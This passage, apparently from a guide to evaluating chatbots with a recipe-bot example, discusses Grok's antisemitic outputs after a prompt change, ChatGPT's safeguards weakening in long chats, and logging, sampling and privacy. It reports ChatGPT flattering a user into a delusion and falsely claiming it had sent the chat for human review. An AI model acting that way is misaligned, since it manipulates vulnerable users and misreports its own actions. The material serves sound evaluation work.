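xAI identified the lines by removing instructions and testing again. This helps to separate a prompt's effect from the model's own tendencies. If a failure disappears when the tester deletes a line and replays the same thread many times, the line contributed to it. If the failure remains under a minimal prompt, the cause is more likely to be in the training or the thread itself.

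Outsiders can't check how well the explanation fits. The company told members of Congress that the posts came from the update and not from the underlying model, according to Jewish Insider. Musk blamed a "system prompt regression" in one post, but complained in another of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as News From The States reports. In some cases Grok also made Nazi references unprompted, which imitation of hateful threads doesn't explain. The old instructions were probably part of the cause, but the model must have learned the content of its replies in training.

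It isn't clear what xAI tested before the update. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether earlier evaluations had shown signs of antisemitism. Other code added the instructions, so testing the intended prompt alone would have missed them. A tester has to check the text the model actually receives. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

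### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

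These safeguards come largely from training, so the problem affects trained behaviours as well as instructions in a system prompt. A developer can't assume a behaviour will last just because the model learned it in training.

Training can also cause such problems. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had given short-term feedback too much weight and hadn't properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

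Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed an extreme case in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and broke free of the delusion after about three weeks with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

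Adler ran some of the messages through automated graders that OpenAI and MIT had published months earlier. The graders classed more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was special, according to Futurism. The sample was 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler studied this one conversation because it had gone badly, so the figures can't show how common the problem was or whether it grew with length. They do show that graders available at the time could have flagged this conversation.

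OpenAI has since added long conversations to its tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations based on real situations. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models, which is a takeover of the kind Khraishi and colleagues studied.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further training and policy changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT still fails. ChatGPT can now use short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, because a request may look harmless without the warning signs that came before it.

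### What to record and which chats to read

Several of these failures would have been easier to find with a record of what the model had read. For the recipe bot, the site could record:

| Record | What it helps to find |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt version and exact model version for each reply | Updates and switches partway through a chat |
| The full input, including reminders and deleted messages | Old instructions or missing context |
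| Replies that a checker rejected | Failures that cooks never saw |
| The time between messages | Problems after a long break |
| Complaints, restarts and abandoned recipes | Failures that no check covers |

The author then needs to read a random sample of chats, which can show how often the bot follows its rules. The author should also read a second sample of chats where trouble is more likely, such as very long ones and those that mention allergies or come just after an update. The author should report the two results separately.

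A model can grade far more chats than a person can read, but when a problem is rare, most of the chats it flags may be false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would flag about 69 of the 70 who show signs and 999 who don't, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

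People's judgements aren't perfect either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of them. Researchers at Stanford recommend caution about companies' estimates of how many users have such conversations, because the estimates come from automated analysis. They also want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs.

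Complaints are useful only if someone reads them. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had sent the conversation for human review, which it had no way of doing. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him. The recipe bot could make a similar false claim to a cook who reports a mistake in a recipe, so its tests should include such a report.

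### The limits that privacy sets

A cook may tell the recipe bot about a son's allergy, a diagnosis or a death in the family. A complete log makes failures easier to investigate, but strangers can then read these things, and a security breach could expose them. The site should tell cooks what it keeps and who may read it, and delete transcripts after a fixed period.

One compromise is to run the automated checks on every chat but store only the results, along with the model and prompt versions. The site would keep full transcripts only from cooks who agree. Those cooks may differ from the rest, perhaps because they are more patient or have less they want to keep private. The author can compare the two groups' pass rates and chat lengths to see whether the stored chats are typical.

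In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a similar method called Private Safety Processing, which analyses customers' content for serious abuse without giving staff access to it. The system then discards the content and keeps only narrowly defined signals of any abuse it found. This protects privacy better than ordinary logging, but developers can't replay a discarded conversation. If the recipe site kept only signals, its author might learn that allergy failures had doubled but not be able to see why.

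When the author has permission to read a failed chat, they can replace it in the test set with a rewritten version. The new script keeps the order of events, the length and the tone, but changes the names, the dish and the family details. The author should run the script several times to check that it still triggers the failure, then delete the original. Details that the failure depends on have to stay. If the bot failed because a parent mentioned a nut allergy forty messages earlier, a script without an allergy wouldn't test for that failure, but the child in it can be invented.
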